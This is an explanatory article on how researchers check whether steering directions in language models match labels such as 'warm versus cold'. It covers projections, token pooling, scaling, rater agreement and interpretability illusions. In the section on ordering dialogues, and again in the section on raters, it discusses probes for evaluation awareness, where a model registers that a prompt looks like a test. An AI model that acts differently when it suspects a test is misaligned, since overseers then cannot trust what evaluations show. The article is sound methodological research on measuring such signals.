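# How well a steering direction matches a human-readable feature of conversation

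## What does it mean for a steering direction to match a feature of conversation?

A steering direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers. Researchers can change the text a model produces by adding the direction to those numbers or subtracting it as the model writes. They can also leave the model alone and measure how far its internal numbers lie along the direction, which gives a running score for a conversation. Both uses depend on a label, such as "warm versus cold" or "in character versus out of character", because the direction itself is only a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. An engineer who watches the score acts on the label, which is a human interpretation and can be wrong. Researchers have put such labels on directions for emotions and on the Assistant Axis, a direction meant to show how far a model has moved from its default character.

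### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, so the list at any depth is the original plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, copy information from one token's residual stream into another's, so the numbers at the last word of a reply can depend on what a user wrote ten turns earlier. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the process repeats.

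An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation. A 1,000-token dialogue therefore produces 26,000 activations in this model, and getting a single score for the dialogue requires choosing a layer and a set of tokens.

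Two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, the 2,304 numbers in an activation give the position of a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but lengths, angles and directions work the same way in it.

### From two sets of replies to a score

The simplest way to get a direction is to collect replies with a feature and replies without it, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write this difference of means as

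v = mean(activations with the feature) − mean(activations without it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two warm replies have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two cold replies have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Then v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5.

To score a reply, divide v by its length to get u = (0.6, 0.8), and take the dot product of u with the reply's activation h:

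score = h · u

Each reply's score is the projection of its activation h on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The warm replies score 6.4 and 9.2, and the cold ones score 3.0 and 2.6. A new reply with activation (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, a little above the cold replies.

Steering by addition uses the same v:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 0.5, the new reply's activation moves from (4, 2) to (5.5, 4), and its score rises from 4.0 to 6.5, which is within the range of the warm replies.

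That rise is guaranteed by the arithmetic, because adding αv always raises the score at that layer by α times the length of v, whatever v represents. A higher score after steering is therefore no evidence about warmth, which can only be judged from the generated text. The projection also loses information, since in a real model it reduces thousands of numbers to one. In the example, a reply with activation (0, 5) scores 4.0, the same as (4, 2), although the two activations are some distance apart. Two dialogues can therefore have the same score without sharing anything a reader would notice.

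### Where directions come from

A difference of means is one of four common sources of steering directions. Another is a probe, a classifier trained on the same two sets of texts. Training adjusts a direction w until the dot product h · w predicts as well as possible which set a text came from. In both cases, someone decides what "warm" means and sorts the texts accordingly before any direction is computed.

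Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, without using labels. A person then looks at texts whose activations lie at the two ends of that direction and names it based on what seems to separate them.

Optimisation finds a steering direction by working from the model's output. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering and detection methods on 500 concepts, includes a version that adds a vector to every token's activation and adjusts the vector to make a set of target replies as probable as possible. No step examines how the model represents the feature in input text, so any name the researcher has for the target replies has not yet been shown to describe the direction.

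Only the difference of means and the probe start from a named feature, and this affects how well their directions match it. Wu and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Difference of means averaged 0.942. Principal component analysis averaged 0.652, even though they ran it only on texts that contained the concept. Texts that share a concept evidently vary most in something other than that concept.

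### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the idea owes much to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and others that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", and a 2022 paper by Elhage and others popularised the term.

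The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature has a direction, and a weak form, in which some do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) advises against building on either. A more immediate problem for labelling is that neither form specifies which name goes with which direction. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its activations were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the first description would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

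### Three claims under one label

Someone who calls a direction "warm versus cold" may mean any of three things.

- Tracking: the score rises and falls with the warmth of the text.
- Steering: adding the direction makes the model's replies warmer.
- Use: the model itself represents warmth along this direction, and its later layers draw on it when they compute the next token.

Tracking a feature and steering it are easy to confuse, and some theory connects them. Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and others that defined a measurement version and an intervention version of the linear representation hypothesis, which are close to tracking and steering. Park and others unified the two versions by choosing a suitable inner product (the rule for measuring lengths and angles). Their proof covers only a model's last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues note that steering for sentiment and detoxification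 works best in the middle layers.

Sometimes a direction that separates two kinds of text also steers the model from one to the other. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for data in JSON, a plain-text format, which the model always wrapped in extra formatting marks. One direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it strongly enough removed the wrapping on every query, while none of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds across several model families that simple measures of how well a direction separates two sets of texts strongly predict how well it steers. The paper calls this a correlation and leaves open whether the model uses the separation.

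A direction can detect a feature well and still fail to steer the model. Galeone and colleagues also asked the model 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about real ones. The difference of means separated the two sets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet when they added it to make the model decline the invented questions, refusals fell and fabrication increased. They suspect that this direction had picked up differences in prompt structure, in which case the perfect score partly reflected the choice of questions. *AXBENCH* found a similar gap between detection and steering on a larger scale. Its probes matched difference of means at detection (0.940 against 0.942) but scored 0.098 out of 2 at steering, against 0.239 for difference of means. Both steering scores are low, and the detection scores alone don't show the difference between them.

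A direction can steer text toward a feature without detecting that feature in text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned by a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few directions at a time. The tokens that one late-layer feature promotes most are all forms of "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. But none of the tokens that activated it most strongly in ordinary text were among those it promotes, probably because it responds to words that "hair" tends to follow. The label "hair" is therefore fair when the feature is used to steer writing toward hair, but would mislead someone using the feature to detect the word. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely work well for both steering and detection.

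**Tracking and steering without use.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this less intuitive combination in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first hidden number. The second could change the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

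The direction that mixes the first two hidden numbers equally and ignores the third has a score proportional to x, so it tracks the input perfectly. We can test whether it steers by running the network on x = 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and replacing the score on this direction with the score from a run on x = 3. The hidden numbers become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The direction passes both tests, but the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs, because its score then comes entirely from the first number, which has no effect on the output. The direction steers only by changing the second number, which is always 0 on those inputs.

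Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in such a small network depend partly on the choice of coordinates. They argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, when it must identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object. They trained a direction in one layer to reverse the model's preference between the names. Copying the activation from another sentence along this one direction cut the preference by 46.7 per cent, but copying that layer's whole activation did not cut it at all (−8 per cent). They attribute this to a pathway that is normally dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Wu and others disputed this explanation in 2024, and offers a more general one. Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole when the remaining parts counteract it, and training that rewards a large effect selects such parts.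 On either account, a large steering effect is weak evidence that the model uses the direction, especially when someone optimised the direction to have that effect.

### An axis and a category

Most of these tests check whether a feature is present or absent, as *AXBENCH* does for all its concepts. That is enough when the feature is a category, but calling a direction an axis from cold to warm is a stronger claim in two respects.

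Replies with an intermediate amount of a feature should score between the extremes. Under the hypothesis in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the projection should be monotonically related to the property, so that more of the property never means a lower score. On a hypothetical direction, cold replies might score about 3, affectionate ones about 8, and merely polite ones 10. This direction would separate cold from affectionate replies perfectly, but an engineer using it would wrongly conclude that a chatbot that had become more formal had become more loving. Tests that used only cold and affectionate replies would not reveal this fault.

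Steering raises the same problem, since a larger α ought to give more of the feature. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, most of the target concept's tokens become more probable as α grows, and then less probable after a peak. They report the same pattern in real models. Wu and colleagues found that judges' ratings of how well a concept came through rose and then fell in the earlier of the layers they tested. A direction that works only over a short range of α may still deserve its label within that range, but researchers have to find where the range ends.

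Each end of the direction also needs its own meaning. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the texts without the feature can either express its opposite or be an arbitrary collection that happens to lack it. The worked example above used cold replies. If it had used arbitrary texts, such as recipes and train times, the high end might still have meant "warm", but the low end would have meant "like a recipe or a timetable" rather than "cold". A principal component has this problem at both ends, because the method doesn't label them, and even the choice of which end counts as high is arbitrary.

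### Why conversation is harder than single words

"King" and "queen" differ in gender and little else, so a researcher can change gender while holding other features constant. This is seldom possible with a feature of conversation such as warmth, because a cold version of a warm dialogue has different words throughout, and often a different length and subject.

Features of conversation also belong to particular speakers. In a complaint to a help desk, the customer may be furious and the agent kind, and averaging scores over all the tokens blends the two. Scoring only the agent's tokens does not fully separate them, because attention heads can carry information about the customer's anger into the activations on the agent's words. Warmth in a conversation is also spread over many turns, so one curt "No" in a long friendly exchange does not make the exchange cold, although it may well produce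 a low score at that token.

The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. With no prior conversation, the probe separated them cleanly on held-out questions. But when the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the assistant gives two reversed answers, false answers scored as more "factual" than true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues thought it plausible that the first direction had never represented truth, and had instead tracked whichever answer was right in the context. If so, the direction was mislabeled from the start, and no test on isolated questions could have exposed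 the error.

They retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find a direction that still worked under the reversal. The new direction worked for general science questions. But after they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness, the scores reversed for questions on that topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The scores also reversed in a role play about chakras. The model had not written either conversation; having the text in its context was enough to reverse the scores. Text presented as a science fiction story had a much weaker effect. When two characters argued for and against the model being conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Steering with the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in one conversation.

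## How are example dialogues put in order along a direction?

To test a label such as "warm versus cold", a researcher scores every dialogue in a collection along the direction, sorts the dialogues by score, and has people or an LLM judge (a language model that rates texts in place of a human) rate a sample for warmth. If the label is right, the ratings should rise along the sorted list. But the order depends on several choices made before any rating, so two careful researchers can get different orders from the same model and dialogues.

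### Choosing a layer

Researchers can compute a direction for a feature at every layer of a model, but they usually keep only one. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this for four features of a model's replies: sad versus happy, bored versus interested, distracted versus focused, and planning versus impulsive. They used eight open models from Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad, and they computed the direction from the difference between the average activations under each instruction. They then scored 40 held-out texts at each candidate layer and kept the layer with the largest Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by the typical spread within a group.

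The best layer differed between features even within one model. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, it was layer 27 for happiness and layer 48 for interest. The separation also varied, from d = 6.29 for happiness to d = 1.54 for focus. Martorell and Bianchi note that these values are optimistic because they chose each layer to make d large. The same problem arises if a researcher sorts the dialogues at every layer and reports the layer that agrees best with the raters. Choosing the layer beforehand, using other texts, avoids this problem.

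### Choosing the tokens

Each token at the chosen layer has its own activation, so a reply of 200 tokens has 200 scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives formulas for several ways to reduce them to one. The simplest are to take the score of the last token, the mean of all the scores, or the maximum. Suppose three replies of four tokens each have these scores:

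| Reply | Token scores | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 8 | 3.5 | 8 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |

Reply A ranks first by its last token, reply B by the mean across tokens, and reply C by the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives a reason for each rule. The last token's activation may summarize the text because it can draw on everything before it. The mean treats every token equally, which dilutes a feature that appears in only a few of them. The maximum picks up such a feature but is sensitive to outliers. In that study, which measured environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two.

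*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared scoring rules for directions computed at the last token. Scoring only the last token was significantly better than using the mean or the maximum in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. According to the paper, this may be only because a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to other tokens, and the experiment did not test directions fitted on all tokens. The safest choice is therefore to score the same kind of tokens used to compute the direction.

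Martorell and Bianchi's results show how much this choice can matter within a single reply. They compared the mean score over a reply's tokens with the score at the token that opens the reply. The median correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the feature. For the feature "interest", the correlation was negative in two of the eight models.

Changing the rule for ordering dialogues can even reverse which ones land at each end of the direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied a direction meant to separate prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like ordinary use in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed it at the last token from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "a real user" versus "an AI evaluator". They tested it on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and on real users' prompts. All six models had a layer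 where the last-token score separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron3-49B, an Nvidia model, this held only in the earliest layers (about 0.8), and later layers were near chance.

Averaging over all of a prompt's tokens did separate the two sets of prompts in Nemotron's middle and late layers, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. A value below 0.5 means the order is backwards, so the test questions tended to score as more like ordinary use than the real users' prompts did. Heidari and colleagues had set the decision threshold on two other benchmarks, where the order was the opposite. The averaged score differed between the sets of prompts, but the sign of the difference depended on the benchmark, so the score can't support the label "test versus ordinary use".

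Small decisions about which tokens enter the average matter too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) leaves out the marker that opens the text and tokens that are only white space. During that project, saving the texts to a spreadsheet file changed the invisible characters that end each line. The model then split the text into tokens differently, and the sign of a headline result changed with it.

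### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the collection's average activation from every activation. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the zero point moves but the order stays the same. Scaling can change the order because it changes how much each number in the activation contributes to the score.

The earlier example had warm replies at (4, 5) and (6, 7) and cold ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Suppose each activation also has a third number that varies widely for reasons unrelated to warmth. It is 300 and −280 for the warm replies, and −310 and 290 for the cold ones. Its average is 10 for the warm replies and −10 for the cold ones, so the difference of means becomes (3, 4, 20). The first warm reply scores 3 × 4 + 4 × 5 + 20 × 300 = 6,032 (dividing by the direction's length would not affect the order). The second warm reply scores −5,554, and the cold replies score −6,185 and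 5,813. The third number determines the order, and the second cold reply scores above the second warm one.

Martorell and Bianchi deal with this by dividing each coordinate of the difference by the variance of that coordinate within the two groups:

w_j = (difference of means in coordinate j) ÷ (average variance of coordinate j within the groups)

In the example, the variances are 1, 1 and 87,050, so the direction becomes about (3, 4, 0.0002). Both warm replies then score higher again (about 32 and 46) than both cold ones (about 15 and 13).

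Real models have such coordinates. In Gemma 3, a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the activation variance. Martorell and Bianchi found that without the division, the separation between poles collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers in the Gemma models, and in Qwen for interest. However, the scaled direction differs from the raw difference of means, which many researchers add when they steer. Sorting along the scaled direction therefore does not check a label for the raw one.

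Scores from different models also need scaling before they can be compared. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a 20-fold difference in average activation length between chat models of similar size. A score of 50 could be extreme in one model and unremarkable in another, so it is better to express each score in standard deviations of its own model's scores.

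Rounding can also destroy an order. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a classifier that used averaged activations at first appeared to perform near chance because it compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, and the low-precision format could only represent numbers 8 to 16 apart at that size. Higher precision fixed the problem. That classifier used distances rather than projections, but rounding can cause the same problem for projections with a large constant offset, so it is useful to centre the values before rounding.

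### Length, speaker and turn number

When a reply's score is the mean over its tokens, the score depends on the reply's length. Suppose a reply opens with a two-token greeting that scores 9 per token, and every later token scores 4. A 10-token reply then averages 5.0 and a 40-token reply 4.25, although both have the same greeting and tone. Length can also differ systematically between the groups that a direction is meant to separate. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, length alone separated one set of texts about refusal with a score of 0.799, where 1 is perfect.

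The balance between speakers has a similar effect. If an angry customer writes 200 tokens with an average score of 2 and a kind agent writes 100 with an average of 8, the dialogue averages 4. If the customer writes only 50 tokens, the dialogue averages 6, although neither speaker's mood has changed. Scoring only the agent's tokens removes this effect. Another remedy is to average within each turn and then across turns, so that a long turn counts no more than a short one. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 rules for combining tokens, including a similar two-step average over four consecutive stretches of text.

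Scores also drift as a conversation goes on. Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each model, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Between the first and tenth turns, the average happiness score fell by 0.63 standard deviations and the impulsiveness score rose by 0.64, with the largest change between the first two turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the text changes too, with vocabulary narrowing and the topic moving further from its starting point with each turn. Drift can also depend on the subject. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), projections averaged per turn often fell during conversations about philosophy and therapy but stayed stable in coding. If someone compares the ninth turn of a therapy conversation with the second turn of a coding session, the difference in score may come from the subject, the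 turn or the labelled feature.

Ignoring turn number can reverse a finding. At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate its own state from 0 to 9, using a side copy of the conversation so that later turns were unaffected. They tested whether the rating rose with the score for each of the 32 combinations of model and feature. When they adjusted for turn number, 13 combinations showed a significant positive relationship and 2 a negative one. Without that adjustment, 7 were positive and 11 negative. For three of the four features, ratings rose over the conversation while scores fell, which hid the relationship within turns.

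A researcher can control for these differences directly by grouping replies by the same speaker at the same turn, with similar lengths and subjects, and checking whether higher scores go with higher ratings within each group. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compares LLM judges with human experts, warns that a rank correlation pooled across groups can rise merely because both sets of scores shift together from one group to the next, even if they hardly agree within any group. For example, if early turns are both warmer and higher-scoring than late ones, the pooled correlation will be positive even for a direction that cannot order two early turns by warmth. Matching on turn number would not remove the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. Choosing another layer would not remove them either, because they were generally consistent across many layers.

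### Sampling the range and rating blind

Reading thousands of dialogues takes too long, so researchers rate a sample. Many read only the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring dialogues, which gives no information about those in between. A better sample covers the whole range. With 1,000 sorted dialogues, for example, a researcher could cut the list into ten bands of 100 and draw five at random from each. If most scores lie close together, this sample will include few extreme dialogues. Drawing equally from bands of equal width on the score scale will include more. Researchers should report which kind of band they used, because extra dialogues from the ends tend to raise the correlation between scores and ratings.

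The raters should not see the scores, and the dialogues should reach them in random order. They also need to rate the same text that was scored, so if the score covers only the agent's words, the question should be about the agent. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages each reply's score over its tokens at layer 20 and has an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the reply separately from 0 to 100. Martorell and Bianchi showed a judge two replies in random order and asked which sounded, for example, happier. They used this to test steering, but the format works equally well for two dialogues from different parts of a sorted list. As a control, they gave the judge pairs of unsteered replies and randomly labelled one reply in each pair as correct. The judge's choice matched the label between 6 and 14 times out of 20, so a small number of comparisons can show an apparent pattern by chance.

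The judge's prompt and the way its ratings are read also affect the result. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate words, reports that omitting a colon and quotation marks around the word lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.12. Using the model's probability for each possible rating, rather than only the rating it writes, raised correlations by up to 0.10. This helps because judges tend to give the same few ratings, which leaves many dialogues tied.

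A model's rating of itself is a poor substitute for an outside rater's, because Martorell and Bianchi's main finding is that asking the model being studied how warm or happy it is works poorly. The model's rating was only weakly related to its average score over the reply before the question. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the feature. When the score was taken at the token where the model begins its answer, the rise in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. By that token, the question itself had moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the rating was more closely related to the direction for a different feature than to its own. Flaws in the directions probably don't explain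 all of this, because replies written under an instruction to sound happy, interested, focused or impulsive scored above replies written under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations.

### What a rank correlation can hide

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order by score with the order by rating. If there are n dialogues without ties, and d is the difference between a dialogue's two ranks, then

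ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a researcher sorts eight dialogues by projection and the raters' order is nearly the same:

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by rating | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| d² | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 504 = 0.88, but this apparently strong support for the label comes entirely from the dialogues at the ends. The middle four dialogues, ranked among themselves, have ratings of 3, 1, 4, 2. Their squared differences also add up to 10, but n is now 4, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. The two dialogues at each end, taken alone, give a correlation of 1. An engineer could therefore use this direction to recognise very warm and very cold dialogues, but not to notice a moderate change. Four dialogues are too few to prove that the middle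 has no order, so the next step would be to rate more dialogues from the middle.

Comparing Spearman's correlation with Pearson's, which uses the actual values instead of the ranks, can expose the same problem. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends computing both, since a higher Pearson value suggests that the extremes account for much of the agreement. Suppose the eight dialogues have scores of 0, 1, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 9 and 10, and ratings of 0, 1, 5.1, 4.7, 5.3, 4.9, 9 and 10. Spearman's correlation is still 0.88 because the ranks are the same as before. Pearson's is 0.998, even though both correlations are 0 among the middle four dialogues.

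Ties limit the correlation in a different way, by lowering the highest value it can reach. Heidari and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how openly each model's output showed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of outputs received 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the direction's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer. But when only 6.1 per cent of ratings are above zero, even a perfect ordering can reach only about 0.41. For Nemotron, with 0.17 per cent above zero, the limit is about 0.07. Heidari and colleagues also tested random directions, which are a fairer comparison because they face the same limit. In four of the six models, the best correlation for the real direction was below the best for random ones. This comparison, rather than the small size of the correlation, is fairly good evidence that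 the direction fails to predict these ratings.

### How far the raters agree with one another

A correlation of 0.4 between scores and ratings is not necessarily weak, because two people rating the same dialogues may agree no better than that. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) puts typical agreement between people on subjective qualities of conversation at a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.5. Agreement is higher on simpler questions. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* found a rank correlation of 0.80 between two sets of human ratings of how familiar 2,545 words are. How closely directions for emotions match human ratings therefore depends partly on how much the raters agree.

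A direction's agreement with raters should be measured the same way as the raters' agreement with each other. *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for language learners, correlates the machine's scores with each rater's separately and averages the results, then does the same for every pair of raters. Comparing the machine's scores with the raters' average instead cancels out some individual quirks and can make the machine appear to agree with raters better than they agree with each other. Both figures should also come from the same dialogues, since people agree more easily about extreme cases. If the raters in the worked example agreed at only 0.4 on a representative sample, a correlation of 0.88 would mostly reflect how easy the four end dialogues were to rate.

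The summary figures are hard to judge without the distributions behind them. Heidari and colleagues also ran a second judge, the same model with looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100. Its average rating for one version of Olmo3-7B, an open model, was 57, but most ratings were either 0 or about 98, and hardly any were close to 57. A histogram of the ratings shows this, and a histogram of the projections shows whether the direction spreads dialogues along a range or splits them into two clumps. A plot of ratings against scores, with a separate correlation for the middle of the range, shows whether it is fair to call the direction an "axis".

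Outputs on which raters disagree are worth reading individually. The two judges barely agreed on which outputs showed awareness of being tested (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at most 0.09). On another version of Olmo3-7B, the strict judge flagged 3.7 per cent of outputs and the loose one 66.8 per cent. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that the strict judge had rated 0 and the loose judge at least 75, and only 4 mentioned being tested. In most of the others, the model was working out how to follow its instructions or play its assigned role. No human had checked either judge, so only reading the outputs revealed that the loose judge had been rating a different feature under the same name.

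## How can a few chosen examples suggest a meaning that the direction lacks?

Researchers have to guess that a direction represents warmth before they can ask raters how warm a set of dialogues is. A principal component comes without a name, and the guess about its meaning is often based on ten or fewer texts at each end. Such a small group of texts usually has something in common, whatever the direction represents.

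### Where labels come from

The most common method is to sort a collection of texts by score and read those at the top and bottom. *The Assistant Axis* does much the same with the roles at the ends of its persona components.

Another method, the logit lens, finds the output tokens that best match a direction. After its last layer, a model scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector stored for that token. The logit lens uses the direction in place of the final activation. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "dear" is (2, 3) and the vector for "invoice" is (1, −2). Then "dear" scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and "invoice" scores −1.0. The researcher reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

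The logit lens uses no dialogues, so an unlucky choice of dialogues can't distort its results. But it skips every layer between the direction's layer and the output. It also shows which words the direction promotes, and these may differ from the words that raise the score. The "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues examined had this mismatch.

A language model can also read the examples and label them. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool in which the small model Qwen3.5-4B writes 30 completions of the user's prompt. The tool averages the layer-21 activations over each completion and finds the top three principal components of the 30 averages. It then sorts the completions along each component and gives examples from both ends to a second model, Llama 3 8B. Llama returns a one- or two-word label, a judgement of which end has more of that quality, and a score for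 how coherent the contrast is. Each label becomes the name of a slider that steers the draft. For a prompt about a thunderstorm, the labels were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

Llama has to label a direction even if the completions at its two ends show no clear contrast, and it is not given the completions in the middle. Mallavarapu and Gu therefore call each labelled direction an "interface hypothesis", a provisional control for one prompt that the writer should test. Sixteen people tried the sliders and rated statements about them from 1 to 7. The median rating was 5 for "the slider labels accurately described the changes" and 4.5, not reliably above the neutral 4, for the statement that the sliders changed nothing else.

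People can find a label useful even when it didn't come from a direction. In a side experiment, eight other people saw only the component labels and the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI chat model, had proposed for the same prompts. They judged 81 per cent of the component labels useful and 84 per cent of the chat model's.

The tool also drops a slider if its label shares four letters in a row with the label of a more prominent one. This keeps the screen tidy, but it hides a sign that the labels may be unreliable. Principal components are perpendicular to each other, so if two of them get the same name, the name does not identify either direction.

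### Three sources for one label

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds directions for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The study then looks for principal components among the concepts the model often detects. It labels each component by combining three kinds of evidence: the logit lens, the concepts at the component's two ends, and the text the model writes when steered along it.

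One of these labels is "concrete versus abstract". At the abstract end, the favoured tokens include "Concepts" and "Theory", and the top concepts include Frustration, Probability and Causality. The concepts at the other end include Eagles, Falcons, Ravens and Beetles, and steering toward that end produced phrases such as "adorable creatures". All three sources fit the label, but they fit "animals versus ideas" equally well. Pillows and Mirrors, also among the 500 concepts, could help decide between the two labels. They should score near Eagles if the direction is about concreteness, but need not if it is about animals. This check is needed even with three sources, because a direction for animals would have produced the same evidence in all of them.

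The study checked its main direction more thoroughly. This direction is the difference of means between concepts that the model often detects and those it mostly misses. The logit lens gave "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other, which suggested confidence or factual knowledge. Prompts about coding and science did score high, and prompts involving self-correction scored low. But prompts about concrete objects scored higher still (+2,661), and prompts about abstract concepts scored far below zero (−2,777). "Concrete versus abstract" also describes this direction fairly well, even though the study gave that label to a component perpendicular to it.

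A label may not fit every example it was based on. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 named individual features from the 20 contexts in which each was most active. It labeled one feature "Tokens immediately preceding 'yes'", but in one of that feature's 20 contexts, the token is followed by "NO".

### The BERT study

The original example of this problem comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that represents sentences instead of continuing them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer for a marker at the start of the sentence. Each number is one neuron's output, and reading it is the same as projecting the activation onto a direction along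 a single coordinate.

The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In the Quora dataset, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a natural label based on those sentences alone. In the question-answering dataset, they all began with a date and described events such as a stadium plan and an air battle. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

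To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten that scored highest for a neuron, some held the ten that scored highest for a random direction, and some were drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
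|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in the randomly drawn sentences, which suggests that the top sentences on a random direction do tend to resemble each other. About four in five random directions have a clear pattern at the end, so finding one is weak evidence that a direction represents that pattern. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

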